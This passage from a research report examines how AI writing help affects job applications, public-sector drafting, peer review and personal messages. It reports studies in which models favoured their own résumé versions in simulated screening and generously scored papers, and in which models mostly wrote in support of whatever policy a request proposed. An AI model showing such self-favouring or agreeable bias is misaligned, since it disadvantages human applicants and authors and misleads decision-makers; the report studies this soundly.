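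Tailored letters helped less as they became common. Tailoring's relationship with callbacks weakened by 52%, and its relationship with job offers disappeared. Employers who had recently hired on the site discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't. The relationship between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past work and reviews, grew 22% stronger.

The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for letters written without the button, falling by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Cui and colleagues infer from this that employers began to distrust all tailored letters. But some of the letters written without the button may have come from ChatGPT, whose use the data don't record. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 a month before the button appeared, and the market-wide figures compare periods before and after without a control group. Generative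 AI is a likely cause of the decline, but the figures can't show how much the button contributed.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the same site. They estimated that before language models spread, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Tailored letters also predicted who would complete the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailored letters much less, and the letters no longer predicted completion. Among letters written with the site's tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

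Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before AI and simulated what would happen if letters told employers nothing at all.

| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Hires per posted job | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gains from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gains from the market | up by less than 1% |

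The most capable workers lose out because they tend to charge more, and without informative letters they have to compete mainly on price. Employers neither gain nor lose much, because lower wages make up for weaker workers.

These are predictions about an extreme case. In the actual market, Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion. Who gets the work could still have changed, but a large shift towards weaker workers should have reduced completion. Employers may have compensated by using reputation scores. If so, the protection is limited. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability, and newcomers have no reputation.

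The decline of the cover letter is consistent with the résumé experiment. An assistant can correct an applicant's grammar, which makes their experience easier to read about without misleading anyone. But employers value a tailored letter as a sign that the applicant has studied the vacancy, and an assistant can make it worthless as evidence of that by doing the tailoring.

Workers may be able to recover some of the advantage by revising the draft. Most sent the AI letter with little or no change, but one standard deviation more editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Cui and colleagues compared applications by the same person, so the link isn't simply due to better workers editing more. It may still partly reflect people taking more care over the jobs that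 suit them best.

### Judgements by recruiters

Freelance clients choose among dozens of strangers for short projects. The best evidence on entry-level jobs at large companies comes from two experiments by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues in *Labor Market Signals*.

In the first study, in spring 2024, 137 students in the Netherlands had an hour to write a letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. One randomly assigned group could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and received a ten-minute guide to prompting. The other group had no access to chatbots. Two recruiters from the chosen company graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

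Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' overall grade by 0.22 standard deviations, an effect that was significant only at the 10% level in the paper's March 2025 version. Weaker applicants gained more, so the letters became less useful for telling applicants apart. Recruiters were not significantly more willing to interview students who had access.

The team thinks this is because ChatGPT mainly improved the parts of the letter that mattered less for interviews. The introduction and closing improved by 0.25 and 0.28 standard deviations. The section on motivation, which mattered most, improved by a statistically non-significant 0.15, even though students had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help with it. ChatGPT also reduced grammatical mistakes by 39% but used longer words, and recruiters found the letters no clearer overall.

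This explanation is plausible but rests on small differences. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.12, so the data don't show that ChatGPT helped the introduction more than the motivation section. The interview result is also imprecise. The estimated odds of a higher interview rating were about 1.3 times as high with ChatGPT, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 2.2, so the study could have missed a useful benefit.

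In the second experiment, 401 recruiters judged some of the same letters. They were no better than chance at recognising which writers had used ChatGPT. Telling them who had used it did not change the average rating, but they rated the best letters more highly, and were more willing to interview the writers, when they knew the writers had not used AI. Strong writers would therefore benefit from proving that they wrote their letters themselves, but they have no obvious way to do so.

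Abbas Nejad and colleagues used a model of the labour market to estimate that less informative letters reduce the market's efficiency by up to 0.8%. The March 2025 version of their paper put the loss at up to 6% using the same experiments, so estimates of this kind depend heavily on how researchers build the model.

### When a model reads the application

The same team had ChatGPT grade the letters without telling it which ones it had helped to write. It consistently gave those higher scores.

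Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this tendency on a larger scale. They took 2,245 résumés people had written before generative AI was common and had several models write their own versions. The models then compared the versions as if screening applicants. After the team controlled for content quality, most models still favoured their own version over the human one. The main measure of this bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models.

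To estimate the practical effect, the team simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people with human-written résumés. The disadvantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

"Self-preference" may be an imprecise name for this bias. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own résumés to those of Llama 3.3, but GPT-4o had no consistent preference between its own and other models' versions. GPT-4o also had one of the strongest biases against human writing, so it may favour the polished style that current models share. If so, an applicant would gain from using almost any assistant, not just the model the employer uses.

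Employers can reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues cut the bias against human-written résumés by 17 to 63%, either by telling the models to ignore where a résumé came from and judge only its substance, or by combining the main model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. The tests used models from the GPT-4o generation and simulated employers, so the size of the problem in hiring today is unknown. Applicants may still face conflicting preferences, since a screening model may favour AI prose while a recruiter who learns that an applicant used AI may prefer a strong letter written without it.

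### Descriptions of men and women

A model may also choose different words for men and women when it writes about a named person. In the best-known study, *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"* (2023), Yixin Wan and co-authors had ChatGPT and an early open model, Alpaca, write reference letters. The letters tended to present men as capable leaders and women as warm and helpful, and details the models made up showed the same bias. Both models are now obsolete, and newer assistants may write differently, so they should be tested too.

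*Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test of German résumés, found a much narrower difference. The researchers combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a job-matching company with 40 names, half male and half female, half German and half Turkish. Each model wrote 1,200 résumés and had to fill in missing details realistically, which left plenty of room for stereotypes. The researchers counted agentic and communal words familiar from research on job advertisements and found no consistent difference between men's and women's résumés.

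The résumés still revealed gender in another way. The team removed the names, replaced masculine and feminine job titles with common forms, and trained a simple classifier to guess whether the original name was male or female and whether it was German or Turkish. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Gender guessed correctly | German or Turkish name guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
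| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 87.7% | 52.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 67.0% | 50.0% |

A few words revealed the person's gender. All three models tended to call women "Fachkraft", a neutral word for a specialist. For men, GPT-4o-mini more often used the masculine "Fachmann", and Gemini more often used "Profi", meaning a professional. The team had merged "Fachmann" and its feminine form "Fachfrau" into one entry but left "Fachkraft" separate, so the classifier could still use the contrast. Merging all three would remove that clue, although a classifier might then use others.

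Because gender can be recovered from the rest of the text, deleting the name may not make an application anonymous, and a screening system that had learned to favour men could act on the remaining clues. Leininger and colleagues point out that being able to recover gender is not itself evidence of discrimination. The models were small, and English has no close equivalent of the German choice between the neutral "Fachkraft" and the masculine "Fachmann", so results may differ with larger models or in other languages.

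Applicants can lower the risk by leaving their name out of the prompt, since the profiles contained no other information about gender. This is harder with a reference letter, because a manager describing a colleague's work will usually write "he" or "she" in the first sentence. The manager could use initials and neutral pronouns in the request, then restore the name and pronouns in the finished letter.

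## AI drafting in government and public institutions

A law or a briefing to a minister can affect people who never read it, and the person who signs it usually speaks for an institution. AI text has appeared in many kinds of public document, but the evidence ranges from measured samples to claims by unnamed officials.

### Where AI text appears

The Economist estimated in September 2026 that AI had helped to draft about one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates, according to *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), Jutarnji list's Croatian republication of the analysis. Ritchie and Baxter (2026), in *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*, report a figure of up to 20% for Canada's House of Commons, where some members deny using AI for their statements. The journalist Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*,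 suspects that the Canadian figure is too high, partly because members already read out many stock talking points.

Counting telltale phrases is no more reliable. PoliticsHome found "I rise to speak" 601 times in about eight months of 2025, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024. But the 2023 count was 227, so the phrase had become rarer while ChatGPT was spreading. No detector was needed in July 2026, when a New Brunswick legislator read out a chatbot's own introduction to "a more natural, flowing version of that section" (Beschizza, 2026, *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*).

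Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, dealt with the problem of formulaic prose by training detectors only on parliamentary documents. They had models summarise older texts and write new versions from the summaries, then trained a detector to distinguish the originals from the AI versions. The detector gives each word and two-word phrase a weight. A phrase that occurs 30 times in the AI texts and 10 times in the human ones, for example, starts with a weight of (30 − 10)/(30 + 10) = 0.5, which training then adjusts. The detector labels a passage as AI-written if the weights of its words and phrases, plus a constant, add up to zero or more.

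The team ran the detectors on newer documents and counted those with at least one flagged paragraph.

| UK year | Written statements flagged | Swedish session | Motions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.4% | | |
| 2022 | 3.5% | 2021–22 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 4.4% | 2022–23 | 1.7% |
| 2024 | 6.1% | 2023–24 | 4.1% |
| 2025 | 8.1% | 2024–25 | 8.0% |
| 2026, to April | 15.5% | 2025–26 | 9.4% |

ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the 2.4% for that year is a rate of false alarms. The rate was already 3.5% in 2022, although ChatGPT came out only that November, so false alarms may become more common as human wording changes. *Calls for greater transparency*, Edinburgh Napier University's press release on the study, reports AI-assisted passages in 243 of about 4,200 UK texts. At those error rates, 100 to 150 of the 243 could be false alarms. But false alarms can't explain the jump in 2026. When the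 detectors were run on whole documents, which produced almost no false alarms, they still flagged 2.1% of the 2026 statements and 6.5% of the latest Swedish motions.

Ministers use written statements to announce policy, so much of the AI text in the UK sample probably came from officials rather than MPs working alone. None of the documents disclosed AI use. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, recommends labelling AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version, but its guidelines aren't binding.

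According to Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law*, the first enacted law known to have been written by AI is a 2023 ordinance on water meters in Porto Alegre, Brazil. A council member had asked ChatGPT for help, and the council passed the bill unanimously before learning of ChatGPT's role. A British act of parliament may also contain text from a language model, according to unnamed officials cited in *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026). Without the drafts, outsiders can't tell whether the model affected the act's substance or only its wording. The officials were reacting to news in April 2025 that the United Arab Emirates planned to use AI to write laws.

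Dunn also reports that British officials use AI to draft emails and summarise ministers' briefings, and that the government used it to analyse departments' bids for money in the June 2025 Spending Review. Some government tools have a narrower role, such as Parlex, which the UK technology ministry, DSIT, describes as a system for searching and analysing parliamentary records. AI may also be creating work for the officials who answer written questions to ministers. The number of questions doubled in 2025, and Commons clerks blamed AI, according to The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026).

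### How a policy paper conveys values

A policy paper can be accurate in every line and still favour one decision. The choices that matter most are which options it lists, which costs it counts, whose interests it names and how certain it sounds. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that an official is briefing the councillors who will decide about the Mill Road library. One draft reads:

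> Closing Mill Road library will save £200,000 a year. Residents will still have a library four miles away. If Mill Road stays open, the council must find the money elsewhere.

Another covers the same option:

> Closing Mill Road library should save the council about £200,000 a year. The people who make its 40,000 visits a year would have to travel four miles or stop going, which would be hardest on those without cars. Shorter hours or a shared building would save less but keep a library on Mill Road.

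| Choice | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Close it, or find the money elsewhere | Close it, shorten its hours or share the building |
| Costs counted | The council's | The council's and the users' |
| Interests named | Residents in general | Library users, especially those without cars |
| Certainty | "will save" | "should save" |

Travel costs alone could change the decision. If half of the visits moved to the other library by car, residents would make 20,000 round trips of eight miles. At 45p a mile, that would cost them £72,000 a year, more than a third of what the council would save. Neither draft gives a monetary value for the other 20,000 visits, which would stop.

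An official who asks an assistant for "a briefing on closing Mill Road library to save £200,000 a year" has supplied one option and one benefit. The assistant's defaults will largely determine the rest of the briefing, and a councillor who reads it may never notice a missing option. Swedish tests by Bruinsma and colleagues suggest the briefing would likely favour closure, since the models mostly wrote in support of whatever policy the request proposed.

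Officials' own drafts reflect values too. A former senior civil servant told Dunn that ministers in the 1990s were "prisoners of their officials", who had a monopoly on advice. An assistant might list an option that a department would rather leave out. The newer risk is that departments that usually approach issues differently will all start from the same model's default approach to a briefing.

People also disagree about what drafting is for. Simon Case, a former cabinet secretary, asked Dunn why anyone would resist a technology that could save so much time on legislation. The computational linguist Emily Bender answers that writing is part of thinking, and that a court case decades later might depend on the meaning of a single word.

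### Human and AI reviews at ICLR

The parliamentary studies measure how much text AI wrote, not whether that text favoured different decisions. The best evidence on the second question from a working institution comes from scientific peer review, where reviewers, like officials, assess a case and advise someone else. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that Pangram's detection software classed 15,899 reviews for the 2026 conference as fully AI-generated.

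Abdulhai and colleagues used these labels to compare about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers, one human and one AI review per paper. They write in their abstract that the AI reviews scored papers "a full point higher", but the averages in their results are 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human reviews, a gap of 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 10. Reviewers could give only even numbers, so the gap is equivalent to raising 15 in every 100 reviews by one step, such as from borderline reject to borderline accept.

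The team also had GPT-4o pick out up to three strengths and three weaknesses from each review. The appendix reports each criterion as a share of all possible labels, three per review, so multiplying that figure by three gives the share of reviews that mention the criterion.

| Criterion | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17.3% | 11.7% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 13.9% | 5.8% |
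| Relevance, as a strength | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Impact, as a strength | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Scalability, as a weakness | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Generalisation, as a weakness | 10.7% | 18.2% |

The AI reviews gave much less weight to clarity and somewhat less to significance (relevance and impact). As with a briefing that leaves out residents' travel costs, each review can look reasonable while the priorities shift across thousands of them. Clarity may count for less because a badly written paper takes a model no extra effort to read, but that is a guess.

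Studies disagree on some of the differences in criteria between human and AI reviews. In the same appendix, human reviewers more often criticised a paper's comparisons with other methods, and AI reviews more often criticised its computational efficiency. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found roughly the reverse on 300 papers from the same conference. Its researchers generated the AI reviews themselves, so the instructions given to the model may affect what the reviews criticise as much as the choice of model does.

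### Why pairing matters

If reviewers used AI more often on good papers, AI reviews would have higher scores even if AI made no difference. The gap between the average scores of all AI reviews and all human reviews is

$$\bar{Y}_{AI} - \bar{Y}_{H} = \delta + (\bar{q}_{AI} - \bar{q}_{H})$$

where $\delta$ is the difference associated with AI use and $\bar{q}$ is the average quality of the papers in each group. When every paper has one review of each kind, the two quality terms are equal and cancel out.

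*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that, at ICLR 2024 and 2025, reviews written with AI help scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers 0.25 points higher. When the study compared reviews of the same paper, the gaps fell to 0.34 and 0.24. The apparent favouritism towards AI-assisted papers was mostly leniency towards weak papers, which were more likely to be AI-assisted.

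Abdulhai and colleagues may not have had a true pair of reviews for every paper. According to one of their captions, the reviews were chosen for their subject, language models. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used the same labels in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* and found only 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind.

Even perfect pairing doesn't show that AI caused the gap, because reviewers chose whether to use it. A rushed reviewer may be both more lenient and more likely to delegate. Sharma and colleagues removed that choice by having GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers on its own. It scored them 1.6 to 2.2 points higher than people had and nearly always gave a 6 or 7, whatever the paper's quality. GPT-4o was therefore lenient without a reviewer's influence, and the smaller gap in submitted reviews suggests that people lowered its scores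 or used it only for wording. Newer models may differentiate more between papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that a newer GPT model also scored ICLR papers too generously but ranked them much as people did, with a correlation of 0.62.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran in 2026. ICML banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the work. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively, and acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer.

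Many reviewers broke the rules, so the two groups differed less in their AI use than the policies intended. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under the ban admitted using a model, compared with 91.5% under the permissive policy. Pangram's software found a smaller difference, classifying 52.2% of reviews under the ban and 37.0% under the permissive policy as human-written. If the policies changed the behaviour of only 15% of reviewers, a difference of 0.01 points in the average would mean a change of about 0.07 points for each of those reviewers, which is still very small.

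The experiment suggests that help with reading and polishing barely affects a reviewer's verdict. It didn't test what happens when people delegate the judgement itself, as many of the reviewers who submitted fully AI-generated ICLR reviews probably did.

### What detector errors could do

All the ICLR comparisons depend on software to say which reviews are AI-generated. Suppose that a share $a$ of the reviews labelled AI are really human, and a share $b$ of those labelled human are really AI. If the errors are random, each group's average moves towards the other's, and

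$$\text{observed gap} = (1 - a - b) \times \text{true gap}$$

If, for illustration, $a$ were 5% and $b$ were 10%, an observed gap of 0.30 would mean a true gap of about 0.35. Random errors therefore make AI reviews look more like human ones than they are.

Detection errors are a bigger problem when they depend on a review's content. If the detector tended to flag bland human reviews, and bland reviewers were also generous and said little about clarity, both findings could appear without any AI use. Emi's check makes this unlikely on a large scale, because the software classed none of the reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated. But this is the company's own test, and it can't cover human reviews that someone later polished with AI. Kim and colleagues cite a study of five detectors that often labelled such reviews as AI-written. The judgement in those reviews was still the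 reviewer's, so including them would probably shrink the measured gap.

Over half of the ICLR reviews showed some AI involvement, but Abdulhai and colleagues compared only the fully human reviews with the fully AI-generated ones, so we can learn little from their results about reviewers who rework a draft carefully. ICLR allowed AI use if reviewers disclosed it, but threatened penalties for false claims and invented references, including rejection of the reviewer's own papers. Abdulhai and colleagues argue that reviewers had every reason to be careful, but they mistakenly base this on a ban on AI-generated reviews.

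### From peer reviews to briefings

A metareview, in which a senior researcher summarises a paper's reviews and recommends a decision, is the closest thing in peer review to a ministerial briefing. Sharma and colleagues detected substantial AI text in up to 49% of ICLR 2025 metareviews. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those with AI-assisted metareviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, equivalent to a chance of about 55% instead of 50%.

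When GPT-4o wrote metareviews alone, it accepted 44 of 230 papers, while the conference had accepted 107, so the extra acceptances evidently did not come from senior researchers copying its verdicts. The researchers may instead have been more willing to delegate the writing when they were accepting a paper. If officials use AI mostly for uncontroversial recommendations, an audit of AI-assisted briefings could similarly mistake that choice for an effect of the AI.

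Evidence from peer review also suggests that officials who consult the same model could end up giving similar advice. Baumann and colleagues generated AI reviews of 60 papers and used embeddings to compare their wording and content. AI reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews. A minister who receives three similar briefings may mistake them for independent opinions.

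In the real ICLR data, average human scores also predicted acceptance better than average AI scores did. A randomly chosen accepted paper outscored a rejected one 82% of the time on human scores and 71% on AI scores, counting ties as half. This doesn't prove people judged better, since the scores helped determine the decisions. Many papers also had more human reviews than AI reviews, which makes the human average more reliable.

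Officials who use AI to assess submissions, such as budget bids or responses to a public consultation, may end up favouring polished writing. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers in response to an AI review, with no new research, and AI reviewers then scored them 0.45 points higher. If a model ranks consultation responses, a trade association's polished submission could gain an advantage over a resident's two angry lines about a library.

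These are inferences from one field to another. Machine-learning researchers know the technology unusually well, and each paper has several reviewers, while a minister may have one briefing and no time to ask for another. But officials often have to clear a text with colleagues who know the subject. The experiments on political paragraphs and on writers' opinions raise two more concerns, that an assistant can make a position sound firmer and that it may draw the official towards that position.

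A government could test this directly by asking officials to write briefings from the same file of evidence and randomly giving half of them an AI assistant. Independent readers would list the options, costs and interests in each briefing, and decision-makers would each read one briefing and choose an option. The government should also record which option each official preferred before writing, to separate the assistant's influence from the official's own priorities.

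## AI drafting in personal messages and self-descriptions

Unlike a councillor reading a briefing about the library, someone reading an apology wants to learn about the sender, and the words are most of the evidence. *Sorries seem to have the harder words* notes that apologies take little effort and that people can make them without feeling regret. They seem more sincere when the sender also gives something up, such as by paying compensation.

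Suppose someone writes to a friend:

> Sorry I missed your dad's funeral. I got the day wrong and then I was too ashamed to ring.

An assistant might turn this into: "I'm deeply sorry that I was unable to attend your father's funeral. Please know that you are in my thoughts." The new version is more graceful, but it leaves out the mistake and the shame, which showed that the sender had thought about what happened. Even a version that kept both might mean less to the friend if they knew AI had written it.

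### Suggested replies

In an early study, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of using AI from the effect of seeming to use it. They tested suggested replies, the short ready-made answers that some messaging apps offer. They paired 438 online workers to discuss a policy issue by text message for about seven minutes. They randomly decided whether each person received Google's suggested replies, and nobody knew whether their partner had them.

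Suggested replies made up 14.3% of messages, and people with access to them sent 10.2% more messages per minute. Using them also made people seem more cooperative and friendlier to their partners. Participants chose how often to use the suggestions, so the team estimated this effect from the random assignment:

$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{difference in ratings due to access}}{\text{difference in share of suggested replies due to access}}$$

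Suppose access raised the share of messages that were suggested replies from 0 to 25% and the partner's rating by 4 points (invented numbers). The estimate would be 4/0.25 = 16 points. The published estimate for cooperation was 15.66 points on the questionnaire's total score. That is the estimated gain from moving from no suggested replies to only suggested replies, and the team excluded pairs who came close to using only suggested replies. At the average share of 14.3%, the gain would be about 2.2 points.

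After the conversation, participants guessed how often their partner had used suggested replies. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22). The more they suspected their partner of using suggested replies, the less cooperative and friendly they found them, regardless of actual use. This result is only correlational, and dislike could have caused the suspicion, since a curt partner may be unpleasant to talk to and also sound automated.

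The evidence that suggested replies make language more positive is weaker. Access to them raised the positivity of people's messages by 0.026 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the increase was no longer significant when the team left out the suggested replies themselves. In a second experiment, each of 291 pairs received Google's suggestions, only positive ones, only negative ones, or none. Negative suggestions made conversations about a third of a standard deviation more negative than Google's or positive suggestions did. However, conversations with Google's suggestions were not significantly more positive than those with none.

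Mieczkowski and co-authors found in earlier work that suggested replies were more positive than human messages, but that people who saw them didn't write more positively themselves, according to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024). These experiments involved brief replies, often between strangers, so their results may have little bearing on a condolence letter that a chatbot has written in full.

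### Choosing what to say about yourself

An assistant can change a self-description by suggesting what to mention. In *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality site. The team had trained three versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences from Airbnb hosts' profiles, so that each version mostly suggested one topic. Each person received inline suggestions from one version, assigned at random. The table shows the average number of words people wrote about each topic.

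| Topic of the writing | Assistant favoured interests | Assistant favoured work | Assistant favoured hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests and hobbies | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

The introductions averaged about 114 words, so hobbies took up roughly 6% of the text with the work assistant and 17% with the interests assistant. Accepted suggestions don't seem to explain all of this difference, because the team's statistical model estimates a difference of 9.9 words even between people who accepted none. The effect on hospitality was smaller, perhaps because the task already called for that topic.

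The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show how much these introductions differed from what people would have written alone. The two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic also knew which assistant each person had used. Still, an introduction could give a guest a different idea of the host even if every sentence in it were true. Poddar and colleagues suggest that people might also come to see themselves differently, but they didn't test this.

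### Whose essays the models write

In application essays, people describe themselves to strangers who will assess them. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 150,000 essays by applicants with over 25,000 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote in response to the same questions. The applicants had applied to the University of California or to an engineering programme at a selective private university. Software measured how often features such as verbs, punctuation and words linked to analytical thinking appeared in each essay.

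The AI essays varied less than the human ones and were most like essays by applicants who had college-educated parents or lived in better-off areas. According to the abstract, they also resembled men's essays, but the results on gender are mixed. The AI essays were closer to the men's on the features that differed most between men and women, but they were more often closer to the women's when the team considered several features together or looked only at applicants from public schools.

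The AI essays as a whole differed from the human ones in how often they used features such as verbs and analytical words. They were closest to one group, but some group had to be closest, so this doesn't show that they were typical of that group.

Jinsook Lee, Alvero, Joachims and Kizilcec found in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) that giving a model demographic details about an applicant did little to make its essays more like those of real applicants from the same group. They compared essays by 30,000 applicants with essays by eight models, which wrote some from the question alone and others with the demographic details.

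A model can infer very little about how an applicant writes from the fact that they are the first in their family to attend college. It can infer much more from a rough draft, as the research on political paragraphs by Röttger and colleagues suggests. Both essay studies therefore describe the models' default voice better than the essays of applicants who start with their own text.

### Suspicion in admissions

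The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied had banned AI but didn't use detection software, so only the people reading the essays could penalise AI writing. To test whether they could recognise it, the team had five admissions officers rate up to 100 essays each, half of them probably written by AI. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time.

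Officers also suspected many applicants who had followed the rules. Detection software's labels matched the officers' judgments for 67.8% of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human, and for 70.4% of those they thought were more likely human. If the sample was evenly split between AI and human essays, officers suspected about 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones.

For each step towards "very likely AI" on a six-point scale of suspicion, officers' ratings were about 0.11 points lower on average, after the team adjusted for the essay's quality and the applicant's background. Whether AI had actually written the essay made no detectable difference to the ratings. As with suggested replies, harsher judgements were associated with perceived AI use, although officers may also suspect AI when an essay seems hollow in a way that the quality measure misses.

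Better writing may offset part of the penalty. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 AI-written essays on average, which corresponds to a chance of admission about 3.5 percentage points lower than that of similar applicants. When Isley and colleagues also adjusted for essay quality, the gap grew to about 6 points. These estimates cover only 2023 and 2024 because the programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

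### When recipients know

Most experiments on personal messages tell readers that AI was involved. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked whether this makes the sender seem like a worse person or makes the message weaker evidence of what the sender is like. Participants imagined organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, then read a message from him. Some saw a label saying that AI had helped write parts of it.

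In the first study, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to communicate as John had. If those ratings are $w$ and $c$, the message's value as evidence of warmth is

$$v = \frac{w}{w + c}$$

Ratings of 8 for a warm person and 4 for a cold one give a score of 0.67. A score of 0.5 means the message doesn't help tell the two apart. John's apology averaged 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it, so the label removed all of the apology's value as evidence. A message blaming the participant rose from 0.39 to 0.50 with the label, but this change was not statistically significant.

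In the second study, another 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

| John's message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

Khadpe and colleagues conclude that AI labels dampen both good and bad impressions. The results for thanks and apologies are clear. For boasts and blame, the label slightly increased warmth, but neither increase was statistically significant. Detecting an increase as small as the one for boasts would take about 370 people per group, and the study had about 35. It is still uncertain whether an AI label softens a cruel message.

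Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, compared personal messages with other kinds of writing. They had 261 people in Japan rate the writers of various texts, then told them what percentage of each text AI had supposedly written or edited, and asked for new ratings. GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the percentages were random.

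Ratings fell further as the stated percentage of AI contribution rose. Readers' ratings of how caring the author seemed fell more for messages to friends and letters of thanks than for factual texts such as encyclopedia entries, by about half a point per question on a seven-point scale. Ratings of competence fell less for the personal messages. The study grouped its apology letter with a political speech and a comment on a news article, so it has no separate estimate for apologies, but one reader doubted an apology's sincerity after learning that AI had contributed just 10%.

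Some readers explained their lower ratings by saying the text sounded mechanical or unnatural. The software had highlighted sentences at random in texts that were entirely AI-written, so the highlighted sentences were no more artificial than the rest. Asking the same questions twice may also have encouraged people to change their answers, but that can't easily explain why higher percentages led to larger drops in ratings.

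Part of the objection may be that the sender didn't write the message, whether or not AI did. In *The illusion of empathy*, Dorigoni and Giardino (2025) had people judge messages about a birth or a terminal illness that supposedly came from a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. People generally thought less of messages from emotionally distant sources, but naming ChatGPT lowered perceived authenticity and respect the most. The study doesn't quite match ordinary use, in which a friend still chooses and sends the words.

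Dating profiles have received less attention in this research. Nakano and colleagues cite work in which AI help improved how people presented themselves. Khadpe and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Airbnb hosts seemed less trustworthy when readers knew that AI had written their profiles. An AI-assisted dating profile may therefore attract more interest until a reader suspects that AI was used.

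### When help represents someone better

Some people's own words convey their feelings poorly. A message can sound cold because the writer struggles with tone or is using a second language, or be brief because a disability makes typing slow. The review *Human 2.0?* describes evidence that AI suggestions increased the empathy people expressed, most of all among those who find empathy difficult to express.

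Recipients may understand this. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why John had used AI, about half of the 145 explanations were that he needed help finding the right words, and only 9 were that he didn't care. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), most interviewees took a partner's use of AI as a sign of effort, though a few found it insincere. One interviewee nearly cried when she discovered that her mother had asked a chatbot how to talk to her. All the interviewees had used AI for such advice themselves, which may have made them more forgiving. Asking a chatbot how to communicate, as the mother did, also shows more involvement than having it write the message.

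The best evidence on second-language writers comes from admissions essays. In data from Isley and colleagues, essays improved after ChatGPT's release, especially those by international applicants, and most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity. In 2025, 69.3% of international applicants submitted at least one AI-written essay, compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. If admissions officers penalise suspected AI use equally in both groups, the penalty falls mainly on the applicants who had the most to gain from help with their English.

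A warmer or clearer message is not always more accurate. For example, an assistant might make two people's apologies both convey regret of 75 out of 100 (an invented figure).

| Writer | Regret felt | Regret conveyed alone | Error alone | Error with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggles with tone | 70 | 40 | 30 | 5 |
| Feels only mild regret | 40 | 40 | 0 | 35 |

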